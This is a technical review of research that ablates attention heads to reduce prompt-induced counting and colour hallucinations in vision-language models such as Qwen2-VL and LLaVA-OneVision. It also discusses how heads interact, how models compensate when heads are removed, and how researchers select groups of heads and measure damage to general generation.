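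Some wrong answers did not copy the prompt. In LLaVA-OneVision, 53.2 per cent of the answers were wrong before the ablation and 42.6 per cent repeated the prompted number, so roughly a fifth of the errors were of another kind. Flipping 83.08 per cent of the 42.6 per cent would add about 35 percentage points of correct answers, close to the actual rise of 38. The rise in correct answers is the more complete measure because the table also counts answers that went from right to wrong, which the flip rate leaves out.

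As a control, the researchers disabled random heads from the same layers. Matching the layers matters because seven of the top heads tested in LLaVA-OneVision are in the first layer, and a random draw from the whole model would seldom include more than one from that layer. If disabling any seven first-layer heads made the model ignore the prompt, a control drawn from the whole model would not reveal it.

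A control of this kind needs many random groups, because groups from the same layers can differ widely. In GPT-2 small, Huang compared the top five copying heads with 1,000 layer-matched groups that excluded those five. The top heads had an average effect of 0.412. The random groups averaged 0.051, and the middle 90 per cent of them ranged from 0.001 to 0.098. With only one random group, Huang could have found almost no effect or one about a quarter as large as that of the top heads. Huang calculated each random group's effect by averaging single-head effects that were already available, but grouped ablation in a vision-language model requires a separate run for each group.

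Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, ran a comparable control on five other models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They studied questions that presuppose something the image contradicts, such as an object that isn't there. Zeroing the heads their method linked to the error lowered the hallucination rate in all five models. Zeroing the same number of random heads left the rate close to the original, averaged over five draws. This is good evidence that the correction depends on which heads are removed. However, the random heads came from all layers, so the control doesn't rule out that removing any group of heads from the right layers would have the same effect.

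### Counting and general ability at the chosen sizes

The researchers also tested whether the ablated models could still count when the prompt was neutral. LLaVA-OneVision improved by 4.35 per cent, while Janus-Pro barely changed. The test must have included images that the model originally miscounted, since accuracy on the filtered images would start at 100 per cent. The improvement is surprising because a neutral prompt contains no false number to copy, and it suggests that the ablation does more in LLaVA-OneVision than stop the copying.

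The study tests more general abilities with CalTech101, a set of pictures in 101 object categories; MM-Vet, which asks open-ended questions about images; and POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the image. The researchers conclude that the ablation does not degrade general performance. The clearest sign of harm is that Qwen2-VL's score on a copying task fell from 100 to 96 with three heads removed. This small drop would be expected if the same heads copy numbers from the prompt whether the prompt is right or wrong.

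These benchmark results support removing ten heads in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro and three in Qwen2-VL. They are weaker evidence about long answers, because a model can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about an object and still write poor descriptions. The study's sample descriptions provide some evidence about long answers. With three heads removed, Qwen2-VL described the two wine glasses correctly, in fluent sentences, and no longer invented the 13 rows and 4 columns. The researchers chose these samples to illustrate the effect, so the samples do not show how often the descriptions were this good.

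### The same heads on a colour task

If the heads copy whatever the prompt claims, disabling them should also help with false claims about things other than numbers. The researchers tested this by disabling the heads found in the counting test and using 493 images from Visual CounterFact, a dataset of objects with known colours. A neutral prompt asked for the object's colour, and false prompts asked the model to describe the object in another colour, one to three steps away on the colour wheel. For a red object, the false colours were orange, yellow and green.

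In LLaVA-OneVision, the ablation reduced prompt-induced hallucinations about colour by 94 per cent. This is strong evidence that these heads do not deal only with numbers, and it makes it less likely that the counting result came from choosing heads that happened to suit the CountBench images.

The 94 per cent is a relative reduction, so its practical importance depends on how common the errors were before the ablation, which the study's other colour results leave unclear. The study defines "format copying" as giving the true colour in the grammatical form of the prompt, and reports that this made up over 90 per cent of the answers from LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro before the ablation. By that definition, fewer than 10 per cent of answers could have given a false colour. Either these errors were rare to begin with, or the 90 per cent includes all answers in the prompt's form, whether or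 not the colour was true.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar transfer. They identified heads using only false claims about which objects were present, then zeroed those heads and tested the models on false claims about attributes and about relations between objects. Hallucinations about attributes fell by 7 to 32 percentage points across the five models, and those about relations by 3 to 20 points. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, for example, the attribute rate fell from 65.4 to 33.0 per cent. The two studies use different models, ways of finding heads and replacement values. Their agreement suggests that some heads in these models support a general tendency to accept what the prompt presupposes.

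### How copying changed in each model

All three models copied false numbers less after the ablation, but they changed in different ways. To describe the differences, the researchers separate an answer's content from its form. Suppose the image shows a yellow banana and the prompt asks for a description of "the purple banana".

| Answer | Colour | Form | Name in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The purple banana" | false | same as the prompt | exact copying |
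| "The banana is purple." | false | new | soft copying |
| "The yellow banana" | true | same as the prompt | format copying |
| "The banana is yellow." | true | new | no copying |

In the counting test, the prompts always gave the number as a digit, so an answer with a digit rather than a word follows the form of the prompt. Before the ablation, almost every answer with a digit was wrong. In Janus-Pro, 43.95 per cent of all answers used a digit, but only 0.50 per cent of all answers used a digit and were correct. After the ablation, only 2.81 per cent of its answers used a digit.

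The researchers then gave the models prompts with the true number and measured how the ablation changed the probability of that number as a digit ("3") and as a word ("three"). Both forms are correct because these prompts contain no error, so the measurement shows how the ablation affects the choice between them.

**Janus-Pro** became less likely to write the digit and more likely to write the word. Its attention to the image rose only slightly, and its counting on neutral prompts hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the ablation mainly stops the model from copying the form of the prompt. Consistent with this, wrong digits nearly vanished, while wrong words fell only from 25.40 to 23.30 per cent. Some wrong digits may have become wrong words, so it is unclear how many of the original wrong words the ablation corrected.

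**LLaVA-OneVision** seldom wrote digits even before the ablation, so most of its errors were false numbers written as words. These fell from 45.62 to 15.29 per cent. With truthful prompts, the probability of the number word also fell by 18 per cent, which the researchers interpret as a drop in soft copying. The largest increase at any layer in the share of attention from the answer's tokens to the image was 12.1 percentage points, early in the network at layer 2, compared with 5.3 in Qwen2-VL and 3.7 in Janus-Pro. The typical change across layers is smaller. Together with the better counting on neutral prompts, the increase in attention suggests that the ablated model relies more on the image.

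**Qwen2-VL** is the hardest to interpret. With truthful prompts, the probability of the digit rose by 13.6 per cent and that of the word fell by 32.6 per cent. In the colour task, format copying rose from 40.21 to 53.95 per cent, but fell in the other two models. The researchers conclude that Qwen2-VL follows the form of the prompt more closely when it corrects a false claim. The colour results support this, but the counting results show the opposite, since Qwen2-VL writes corrected numbers as words. Answers with a digit fell from 28.49 to 4.53 per cent of the total, and the correct answers among them fell from 0.05 per cent to none.

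The changes under truthful prompts suggest that removing heads may also have a side effect. If the two figures for Qwen2-VL are percentage points, the combined probability of "3" and "three" fell by 19 points, although the prompt and the image agreed. The measurement covers only one token, so the model may have started its descriptions differently. Either way, removing three heads changed how Qwen2-VL answers prompts that contained no error.

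The researchers don't settle what causes these differences, but they suggest that LLaVA-OneVision benefits most because its top-ranked head attends to nearby text, so disabling it leaves image processing intact. Janus-Pro doesn't fit well with this explanation. Removing its top ten heads barely affected counting on neutral prompts, even though the top-ranked one attends almost entirely to the image.

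### Why Qwen2-VL's flip rate fell to 3.43 per cent

Qwen2-VL's flip rate is nearly the same with three heads removed as with five. Its rates for three, five and ten heads correspond exactly to 235, 234 and 12 cases out of 350. If the sample size is 350, removing the fourth and fifth heads changed the total by one case. That sample size is a guess, since the other two models' grouped rates don't fit a common total in the same way. The drop from 66.86 per cent at five heads to 3.43 per cent at ten is far too large to be sampling error.

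Removing all ten heads also gives a lower flip rate than removing any one of them alone. Disabling only the tenth head, L8H13, corrected 5.48 per cent of the hallucinations, and each of the other nine corrected more on its own. Disabling all ten together gave a flip rate of only 3.43 per cent. Adding the last five heads to the group therefore undid corrections that removing the first five had achieved.

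The collapse must begin somewhere between six and ten heads, because removing five still works well. The researchers didn't test six to nine, so the flip rate may have fallen gradually or collapsed with the sixth head. The heads added after the fifth are L14H13, L0H10, L7H3, L0H24 and L8H13. LLaVA-OneVision's own group of ten also includes a head labelled L0H24, and its flip rate still rises when all ten are removed. Both models are built on Qwen2-7B, so this is weak evidence that the collapse comes from one of the other four heads or from the combination.

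The researchers infer from the fall in the flip rate that Qwen2-VL depends on a few highly specialised heads and that removing more "begins to interfere with general generation behavior". In the January 2026 version, all the later experiments use the number of heads chosen for each model. The benchmark scores and sample descriptions for Qwen2-VL therefore come from the model with three heads removed, and don't show what it writes with ten removed.

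A flip requires the true number, so several different kinds of answer to "Describe the four waterlilies" would all lower the flip rate when the image shows three:

| Answer with ten heads removed | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A fluent description of four waterlilies | The prompt's number is reaching the answer again |
| A fluent description of some other wrong number | The model has lost the count, or can't use it |
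| A fluent description with no number | The model has stopped mentioning quantity |
| Repetitive or broken text | General damage to generation |

Only the last of these clearly matches what the researchers describe. Random guessing is unlikely to explain the counting accuracy of 3.43 per cent. That accuracy is for images with two to nine objects, and a model that picked evenly from those eight numbers would be right about 12.5 per cent of the time. A model that always wrote the same small number could still score this low, because few of the hallucinations involve images with only two or three objects.

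A return to the prompted number is a serious possibility, and the results of Jiang and colleagues show how it could happen. They found some heads that drive hallucination and others that resist it. Zeroing the resisting heads raised the hallucination rate. Zeroing equal numbers of both kinds gave a rate between those from zeroing each kind alone. This rate was often close to or above that of the unmodified model, so in these cases removing the resisting heads cancelled most or all of the benefit of removing the others.

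Something similar could happen in Qwen2-VL if some of the sixth to tenth heads help the true count reach the answer. Disabling each of these heads alone corrected 5 to 7 per cent of the hallucinations, which seems to be evidence against this, but the flip rate doesn't count correct answers that become wrong when a head is disabled. A head could therefore rank in the top ten even if it helps the model avoid the false number in many images.

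General damage is also plausible. The universal heads that Bair and colleagues found were mostly in the first two layers, and five of the top ten heads in Qwen2-VL are in the first layer. The small loss on the copying task after removing three heads is also consistent with general damage. However, removing five heads gave almost the same flip rate as removing three, and removing seven first-layer heads from LLaVA-OneVision caused no comparable failure.

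A small experiment could decide between these explanations. Running Qwen2-VL with ten heads removed on 350 prompts, with answers of up to 75 tokens, takes about 26,000 forward passes, compared with the millions needed to rank the heads. The study's rule sorts answers into those that match the prompt, those that match the image and those with no number. A high share of prompt matches would suggest that the model had gone back to copying. If most answers matched neither the prompt nor the image, reading a few dozen would show whether the model had lost the count or the ability to write. Asking the same ablated model how many waterlilies there are, with no false number in the prompt, would help separate these cases, since a model that had only gone back to copying should still answer "three".

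## Why removing a group differs from adding up single removals

Single-head flip rates don't determine the flip rate of a group, because a ranking measures each head while the others still work. The collapse in Qwen2-VL is an extreme case of this problem.

### What independent heads would do

Suppose that removing a group corrects a sample whenever removing any one of its members would, and that each head corrects its own random share of the samples. A sample then stays wrong only if every head in the group fails to correct it. If $F(h_i)$ is the flip rate of the head ranked $i$-th, the flip rate of the group would be

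$$F_{\text{ind}}(m) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - F(h_i)\bigr).$$

For the top three heads in Qwen2-VL, this gives 1 − 0.611 × 0.731 × 0.833 = 0.628. The table compares such predictions with the flip rates in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, in per cent. The predictions are calculated here from the study's single-head rates and do not appear in the study.

| Model | $m=3$: predicted | observed | $m=5$: predicted | observed | $m=10$: predicted | observed |
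|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 62.8 | 67.1 | 68.4 | 66.9 | 77.3 | 3.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 59.2 | 65.1 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 86.0 | 77.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 77.9 | 72.4 | 88.4 | 73.7 | 95.8 | 83.1 |

For groups of up to five heads, the formula is off by at most 6 percentage points for Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. For LLaVA-OneVision, its estimates are too high at every group size, by 15 points at five heads. At ten heads, its estimates are too high for all three models, by 8 points for Janus-Pro, 13 for LLaVA-OneVision and 74 for Qwen2-VL.

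Some of the smaller gaps between predicted and measured flip rates may be due to different samples. Qwen2-VL's single-head rates appear to come from 383 samples and its group rates from 350. If the 350 were all among the 383, the flip rate for three heads on the full set could be anywhere from 61 to 70 per cent, which includes the prediction. Under the same assumption, the rate for ten heads could be at most 12 per cent.

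The formula can also fail when the heads don't interact at all. Some pictures are probably easy to correct whichever head the researcher removes, so different removals correct many of the same samples and the group corrects fewer than predicted. If the overlap is complete, the group does no better than its best single head. LLaVA-OneVision's group rates are all well above its best single rate of 49.0 per cent, so overlap alone could explain why they fall below the prediction. Overlap can't explain Qwen2-VL's result, because removing its group of ten heads does worse than removing any one of them alone.

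### How one removal changes the effect of another

A finer score than the flip rate is more useful for separating the causes. Let the margin be the logit of "four" minus the logit of "three", where a logit is the model's raw score for a token. The model writes "four" when the margin is positive and "three" when it is negative. The interaction between two heads is the part of their joint effect that the single effects leave out:

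$$I(a,b) = E(\{a,b\}) - E(a) - E(b).$$

Larger groups also have interactions among three or more heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of removing a group is exactly the sum of one term for each of its non-empty subsets. A group of ten heads has 1,023 such terms, and removing the heads one at a time measures only ten of them.

The following invented cases all start from a margin of 2.

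| Relation between heads A and B | Without A | Without B | Without both, if effects added | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both do the same job | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| B compensates for A | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| B works against A | −1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B needs A's output | −1 | −1 | −4 | −1 |

Two heads can do the same job. For example, each might carry the prompt's number towards the answer, and a later MLP writes the wrong answer, "four", if it receives the number from either head. Removing one head changes nothing, but removing both corrects the answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this an OR gate and describes finding such gates as an open challenge for circuit discovery. A ranking by single removals would put both heads near the bottom, so a group made up of the top ten would miss them.

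The flip rate can show the same pattern even when the heads' effects on the margin add exactly. Suppose the image contributes −1 and each of two heads contributes 2, so the margin is 3. Removing one head lowers the margin to 1, and the model still writes "four", but removing both lowers it to −1 and flips the answer. Samples like this would make a group flip more answers than the independence formula predicts, which may explain why removing three heads did so in Janus-Pro.

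Heads that share keys and values may be redundant. Bair and colleagues sometimes found several heads for one skill in the same key/value group, and suggest that such heads read the same stored information in parallel. The two top-ranked heads in both Qwen2-based vision models, L0H3 and L0H6, probably share a key/value head. But each corrects many samples on its own, so they can't be fully redundant.

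If head B depends on head A's output, the two form a chain, or AND gate. For example, head A in the first layer might mark "four" as a quantity, and head B, ten layers later, might copy whatever carries that mark. Removing either head breaks the chain, so removing the other as well has no further effect. If each removal corrects the same 40 per cent of samples, removing both also corrects 40 per cent, whereas independent effects would correct 64 per cent. In both Qwen2-based models, L11H15 ranks among the top four alongside heads from the first layer. It might form a chain with them, but the study didn't test for one.

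When heads have opposing effects, the flip rate can be misleading even if their effects on the margin add exactly. Removing A lowers the margin from 2 to −1 and corrects the answer. Removing B raises it from 2 to 4, which doesn't change the flip rate because the answer was already wrong. Removing both leaves a margin of 1, so the model again outputs the wrong answer, "four".

The margin doesn't measure damage to a head's other functions. Suppose three heads each push the model towards "four" and also help keep its sentences coherent, and any one of them is enough for coherence. Removing one or two looks like pure gain, but removing all three breaks the text, and testing each head alone gives no warning of this. Redundancy can also make it necessary to remove a larger group, because several heads may each be enough to produce the false number.

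### Self-repair

Self-repair differs from plain redundancy because the remaining heads change what they contribute. In the table's second case, A contributes 3 to the margin, B contributes 0.5, and the rest of the model contributes −1.5. Removing A raises B's contribution to 2.5, so the margin falls by only 1, a third of A's contribution.

The best-known example comes from a 2022 study of GPT-2 small by Kevin Wang and colleagues. They used the task that Li and Janson later used, in which the model completes a sentence with one of two names. Three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name. Gong and colleagues recount that the correct name normally leads the other by 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups along with the name-movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual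 effects.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues called the same kind of compensation the "Hydra effect". Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text. They found self-repair throughout, but the later layers generally restored only part of the head's direct effect. The amount varied greatly between prompts, and on some prompts the later layers overcorrected.

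Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that help compensate for a removed head. One is the rescaling step before the final prediction, which brings the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the stream by a tenth, this step enlarges everything that remains by about 11 per cent, including other contributions to the same answer. The other is a small set of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less when the head is removed.

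Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the second kind of mechanism explains self-repair in general. On their account nothing switches on after an ablation, because the compensating parts were working against the signal all along. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal from the ablated part, with 1 for the normal model and 0 for a model without the signal, a later component $r$ contributes

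$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. For example, if $\text{own}_r = 2.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, it normally contributes 0.5 but contributes 2.5 when the signal is removed, as head B does in the self-repair example.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models of seven to nine billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set the signal in these neurons to several strengths and measured the response of 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. If a component had switched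 on only after losing the signal, its response would have shown a bend.

This is good evidence against sudden recruitment in these models, but it covers less than the general claim. The researchers chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and their main test covered neurons and other directions inside the network, not whole heads. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. The rescaling step explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, so its importance probably depends on the model and task.

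Gong and colleagues, by contrast, describe backup heads as dormant until an ablation activates them. On either account, a single-head ranking tends to miss compensating heads, which matters more for choosing a group than the disagreement does. On GPT-2 small, ranking by single removals separated the eight backups from the other heads with a ROC-AUC score of 0.603, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Gong and colleagues instead ranked heads by how much each one's effect grew after the name-movers were removed, the score rose to 0.941. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of only about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name-movers in particular.

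The same idea would work for prompt-induced hallucination. After first ranking Qwen2-VL's heads, the researcher would remove the top three and rerun the loop on the other 781 to see which flip rates had grown. This would roughly double the computation needed for the ranking.

Compensation also changes as the group grows. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small text model. As they are removed, the surviving retrieval heads contribute less and the backup response grows. Heads that normally suppress copying also compensate by suppressing it less, but by the tenth removal almost no suppression remains, so an eleventh removal could hurt more than the earlier ones did. Something like this could produce a sudden collapse in a larger model, although nobody has traced it in Qwen2-VL.

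### Head attribution

Single removals can miss heads, so some methods rank heads using group removals instead. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, head attribution, in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, after learning very little from single removals. They asked models to name the main object in a photograph. In 80 per cent of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the logit.

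Head attribution works on one photograph at a time:

1. Pick 75 per cent of the heads at random (768 of the 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5-7B) and block the image information that reaches the text through them.
2. Record the logit of the correct word, on a scale from 0 with all heads blocked to 1 with none blocked.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times with new random picks.
4. Fit a linear model to 80 per cent of the results and test it on the rest.

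The linear model is

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h,$$

where $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked. The coefficient $\theta_h$ is the head's estimated contribution, and the ranking sorts heads by it.

Despite the interactions described above, a linear model explained more than 77 per cent of the variation in the logit on average in each of the ten models tested. The ranking was also more useful than one from single removals. Kim and colleagues counted how many top-ranked heads they had to keep to preserve 80 per cent of the logit, and how many they had to block to push it below 20 per cent. Head attribution needed the fewest heads on both measures. Lowering the logit took far more heads than preserving it, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers interpret this as a sign of redundant heads.

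The share of heads blocked determines which interactions the method detects. If heads A and B do the same job, A makes a difference only when B is off. A's coefficient is therefore about 0.75 of the pair's joint effect when 75 per cent of heads are off, 0.02 when 2 per cent are off, and zero when A is removed alone. In a chain, A matters only while B is on, so its coefficient is about 0.25 of the joint effect with 75 per cent of heads off and 0.98 with 2 per cent off. Heavy removal thus gives redundant heads larger coefficients and heads in chains smaller ones. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, removal rates above 50 per cent gave better rankings, which fits a task with much redundancy.

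Their version would not find the heads that copy "four" from a prompt, because it replaces only the keys and values of the image tokens, using averages from 100 other photographs. Every head can still attend to the text. A version for hallucination would have to replace the head's whole output, or the keys and values it receives from the prompt. The method is also slow. For a one-word answer, one photograph takes 0.81 hours on an RTX 6000 graphics card, and 200 photographs take about 160 hours. Descriptions of up to 75 tokens would take much longer.

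### Compressed sensing

Bair and colleagues also remove random groups, but much smaller ones. Their method is based on compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. Here the signal is the list of head effects, and they assume that only a handful of heads matter for a given skill.

For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, they drew 100 groups, each with 2 per cent of the 1,024 heads, so that each head appeared in about two groups. They zeroed one group at a time and measured accuracy on 100 problems from GSM8K. If $y$ lists the $n$ accuracies and $\Phi$ has a 1 wherever a head was off in a given run, the estimated effects are

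$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2n}\bigl\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\bigr\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert x\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with no heads removed. The first term rewards a good fit. The second penalises the total size of the effects and pushes most of them to exactly zero, which makes it possible to estimate 1,024 numbers from 100 measurements. The heads with the most negative values form the group.

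Zeroing the top five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 78.5 per cent. Replacing the heads' outputs with their means instead of zeros gave a similar drop of 36.3 points. Zeroing five random heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, with wide variation, so the choice of heads mattered. The average over four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point when the top five were zeroed, partly because the selection had excluded universal heads.

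Judging by the number of evaluations, the method appears to need very little compute. The table shows the drop in the targeted skill, in percentage points, after removing the top five heads that each method found in Llama-3.1-8B. The greedy search reruns the whole loop after each removal.

| Skill | Greedy search (5,120 evaluations) | Single-head loop (1,024) | Compressed sensing (100 or 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
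| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Coding | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

These counts don't include the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 groups at three removal rates. Running all nine combinations from scratch takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the single-head loop. Grouping saves evaluations only for someone who already knows suitable settings or reuses the same runs.

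Compressed sensing assumes that the effects of removing individual heads add up, and with 1 to 5 per cent of heads off at a time, it can barely detect pairs that do the same job. Bair and colleagues treat interactions as noise, but one of their own results suggests that interactions may matter. In mathematics, removing the first head lowered the score by 28.1 points, and removing the second to fifth lowered it by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8. If effects added up and the ranking was right, each removal should have lowered the score by less than the one before. Either the ranking below the first head is unreliable, which is likely with so few measurements, or the later removals did more damage because the earlier heads were gone.

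Compressed sensing was also compared with ProxySPEX, which estimates interactions between heads explicitly. With 500 evaluations on the 96 heads of three layers, ProxySPEX found five heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points. Compressed sensing achieved a 41.1-point drop with 300 evaluations on the whole model. Modelling interactions brought little benefit here, but ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the evaluations its developers used in similar experiments.

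### Greedy selection and Shapley values

In the table, greedy search did best on all four skills. Unlike a fixed ranking, it can find a backup head after removing the head that the backup compensates for, and it can stop when no further removal helps. But it will not find two heads that do exactly the same job, because removing either one first has no effect and so gives the search no basis for choosing it.

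A full greedy search for ten heads in Qwen2-VL would take 7,795 evaluations. Searching only the ten heads already ranked would take 55. Removing all ten and then restoring them one at a time would take just ten evaluations and would show whether a single head is responsible for the collapse.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a head's effect over every order in which the researcher could remove the heads. In the notation used here,

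$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[E(P\cup\{h\}) - E(P)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the number of heads and $P$ is the set removed before $h$ in a given order. The values always sum to the effect of removing all the heads, so they account for every interaction. In the self-repair example, head A lowers the margin by 1 if it goes first and by 3 if it goes second, which gives it a value of −2. Head B gets −1.5, and the two sum to the joint effect of −3.5.

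Exact values are impractical to compute for a whole model, since even one random order of 784 heads takes 784 evaluations, as many as the single-head loop. They are feasible for a shortlist of ten heads, which form only 1,024 groups. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) applies the formula to attention heads, but it divides up the predictions of a separate classifier whose inputs are measurements from the heads. It doesn't remove any heads from the language model.

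Shapley values are also a limited guide to group size. In the table's example, each head gets −1.5 whether the two heads do the same job or form a chain, yet the researcher has to remove both heads in the first case and only one in the second. Averaging over all groups can show how important a head is overall, but not which other heads must be removed with it.

### Harmful heads in CLIP

In some models, removing heads improves ordinary performance, so the gains from single and joint removals can be compared directly. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They used a Chinese version with 144 heads and tested it on finding the picture that belonged to a caption. They ablated heads only partially, multiplying a head's attention to the image tokens by 0.1 and shifting the remaining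 weight to a summary token.

The score was mean recall, which averages the shares of captions for which the right picture ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten. It started at 79.9 per cent. Disabling the most harmful head raised it to 81.1, and disabling any one of the next four alone raised it by 0.8 or 0.9 points. When Lin and colleagues disabled together all the heads whose single removal had helped, the score rose to 82.5.

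Removing the heads together helped, but the gain of 2.6 points is well below 4.6, the sum of the five best single gains. The shortfall probably comes partly from interactions between heads and partly from chance. Among 144 heads, some will look harmful on one set of pictures by luck, and removing them won't produce a real gain. Consistent with this, the joint gain was only 1.5 points on the test set, which the researchers had not used to pick the heads.

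Lin and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm to choose whole groups. It scores many candidate sets of heads, recombines the best ones and repeats, so it never relies on the effect of removing a single head. For an English CLIP model, it scored groups on 1,000 captioned photographs. On a separate benchmark, removing the chosen group raised the share of captions matched to the right natural image from 74.8 to 77.4 per cent, but lowered the share for non-natural images from 17.1 to 14.6 per cent. Some of the heads that did harm on photographs were evidently useful for other kinds of picture, which the search could not detect because it scored groups only on photographs.

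## When removal starts to damage general generation

Removing heads can improve one kind of output and harm another. This happened with natural and non-natural images when Lin and colleagues removed their chosen group of heads from CLIP. A model that generates text can fail in more ways than one that only matches images with captions, and each kind of damage needs to be measured separately.

| Form of damage | Possible measure | What the measure can miss |
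|---|---|---|
| Repetition or broken text | Share of repeated phrases, caption-overlap scores, human ratings | Fluent text that is false |
| Missing answers | Share of answers the scoring rule can't use | Wrong answers in the right format |
| Failure to copy on request | Accuracy at repeating a given sentence | Errors in longer or less familiar text |
| Lost visual accuracy | Counting with a neutral prompt, POPE, MM-Vet | Decline late in a long description |
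| Lost language ability | Perplexity or KL divergence on ordinary text, text-only benchmarks | Mistakes that build up as the model continues from its own words |

### What the damage looks like

Extreme repetition is easy to recognise, as when Llama-3.1-8B kept repeating one sentence of its reasoning after a universal head was removed. Milder cases take closer reading. Yang and colleagues print descriptions from LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without their intervention, which switches off attention to text in 20 heads whenever that attention exceeds a threshold. The original description of a dog with a frisbee has 76 words and ends with a bench that was presumably invented. The new one has 47 words and omits the bench, but it also leaves out where the dog and the frisbee are, and it says in three different ways that the dog is playing.

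Shorter descriptions can make a hallucination rate look misleadingly low, because a model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to mention a false one. Yang and colleagues skipped the last step of a rival method because it shortened the answers by nearly 40 per cent, which would have made the comparison unfair. However, they do not report the average length of their own method's answers.

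In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, some answers to overstated prompts matched neither the prompt nor the image, although the paper doesn't discuss them as damage. The table shows the percentage of such answers, calculated from the study's match rates.

| Model and heads removed | Before | Random heads removed | PIH-heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 10 | 11.7 | 13.7 | 20.8 |
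| Qwen2-VL, 3 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 26.1 |
| Janus-Pro, 10 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 18.9 |

The random heads came from the same layers, so the increase seems to depend on which heads the researchers removed. Some of these answers contain no number, and the study's breakdown into digits and words seems to leave them out. If so, they rose from about 2 to 10 per cent of the total in Qwen2-VL, and another 16 per cent gave a number that was neither the prompted nor the true one.

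This is only weak evidence of damage. An answer like "several cats" is a sensible way to avoid a false number, and a wrong third number may be a miscount that copying used to hide. Qwen2-VL's counting accuracy with a neutral prompt hardly changed (78.5 per cent before removal and 79.3 after). Still, with the group size that worked best, a quarter of the model's answers gave neither number, and the flip rate doesn't show this.

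In the copying test, the models had to repeat a sentence such as "There is a dog in the image" if the image contained a dog. Of the three models, only Qwen2-VL scored lower after heads were removed, and its loss was small. The object was always in the picture, so a model could score 100 by repeating every sentence without checking the image. The test is also weak evidence of how well a model can copy a long name or a serial number.

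The study's other general benchmarks, MM-Vet and POPE, also use images, so they can't show whether the ablated model has become worse at translating a sentence or summarising a letter. Testing that would require text-only benchmarks like those Bair and colleagues used.

### Perplexity, divergence and caption overlap

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text it didn't write. If $S$ is the removed group and $c_t$ is everything before word $t$, including the image and the prompt, then

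$$\text{PPL}(M\setminus S) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{M\setminus S}(y_t \mid c_t)\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words at each step. If perplexity rises after an ablation, ordinary text has become harder for the model to predict.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the ablated model with the original across the whole vocabulary:

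$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} P_M(w \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{P_M(w \mid c_t)}{P_{M\setminus S}(w \mid c_t)} .$$

The divergence is zero when both models give every word $w$ the same probability. It detects changes in probability even when the chosen words stay the same, but it doesn't distinguish harm from improvement. If an ablation makes the model write "three" where it used to write "four", the divergence rises whether or not the new answer is correct, so researchers should calculate it on neutral inputs, where the original model's answer needs no correction.

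*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) used this measure on PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model. Replacing the image tokens' vectors in late layers with the same tokens' vectors from early layers gave an average divergence of 0.20. Doing the same to the text tokens gave 34.23, so the words the original model favoured had almost no chance of appearing. The text tokens include the position that predicts the next word, which probably explains much of the difference. A head ablation that gave a divergence near 34 would have ruined the model.

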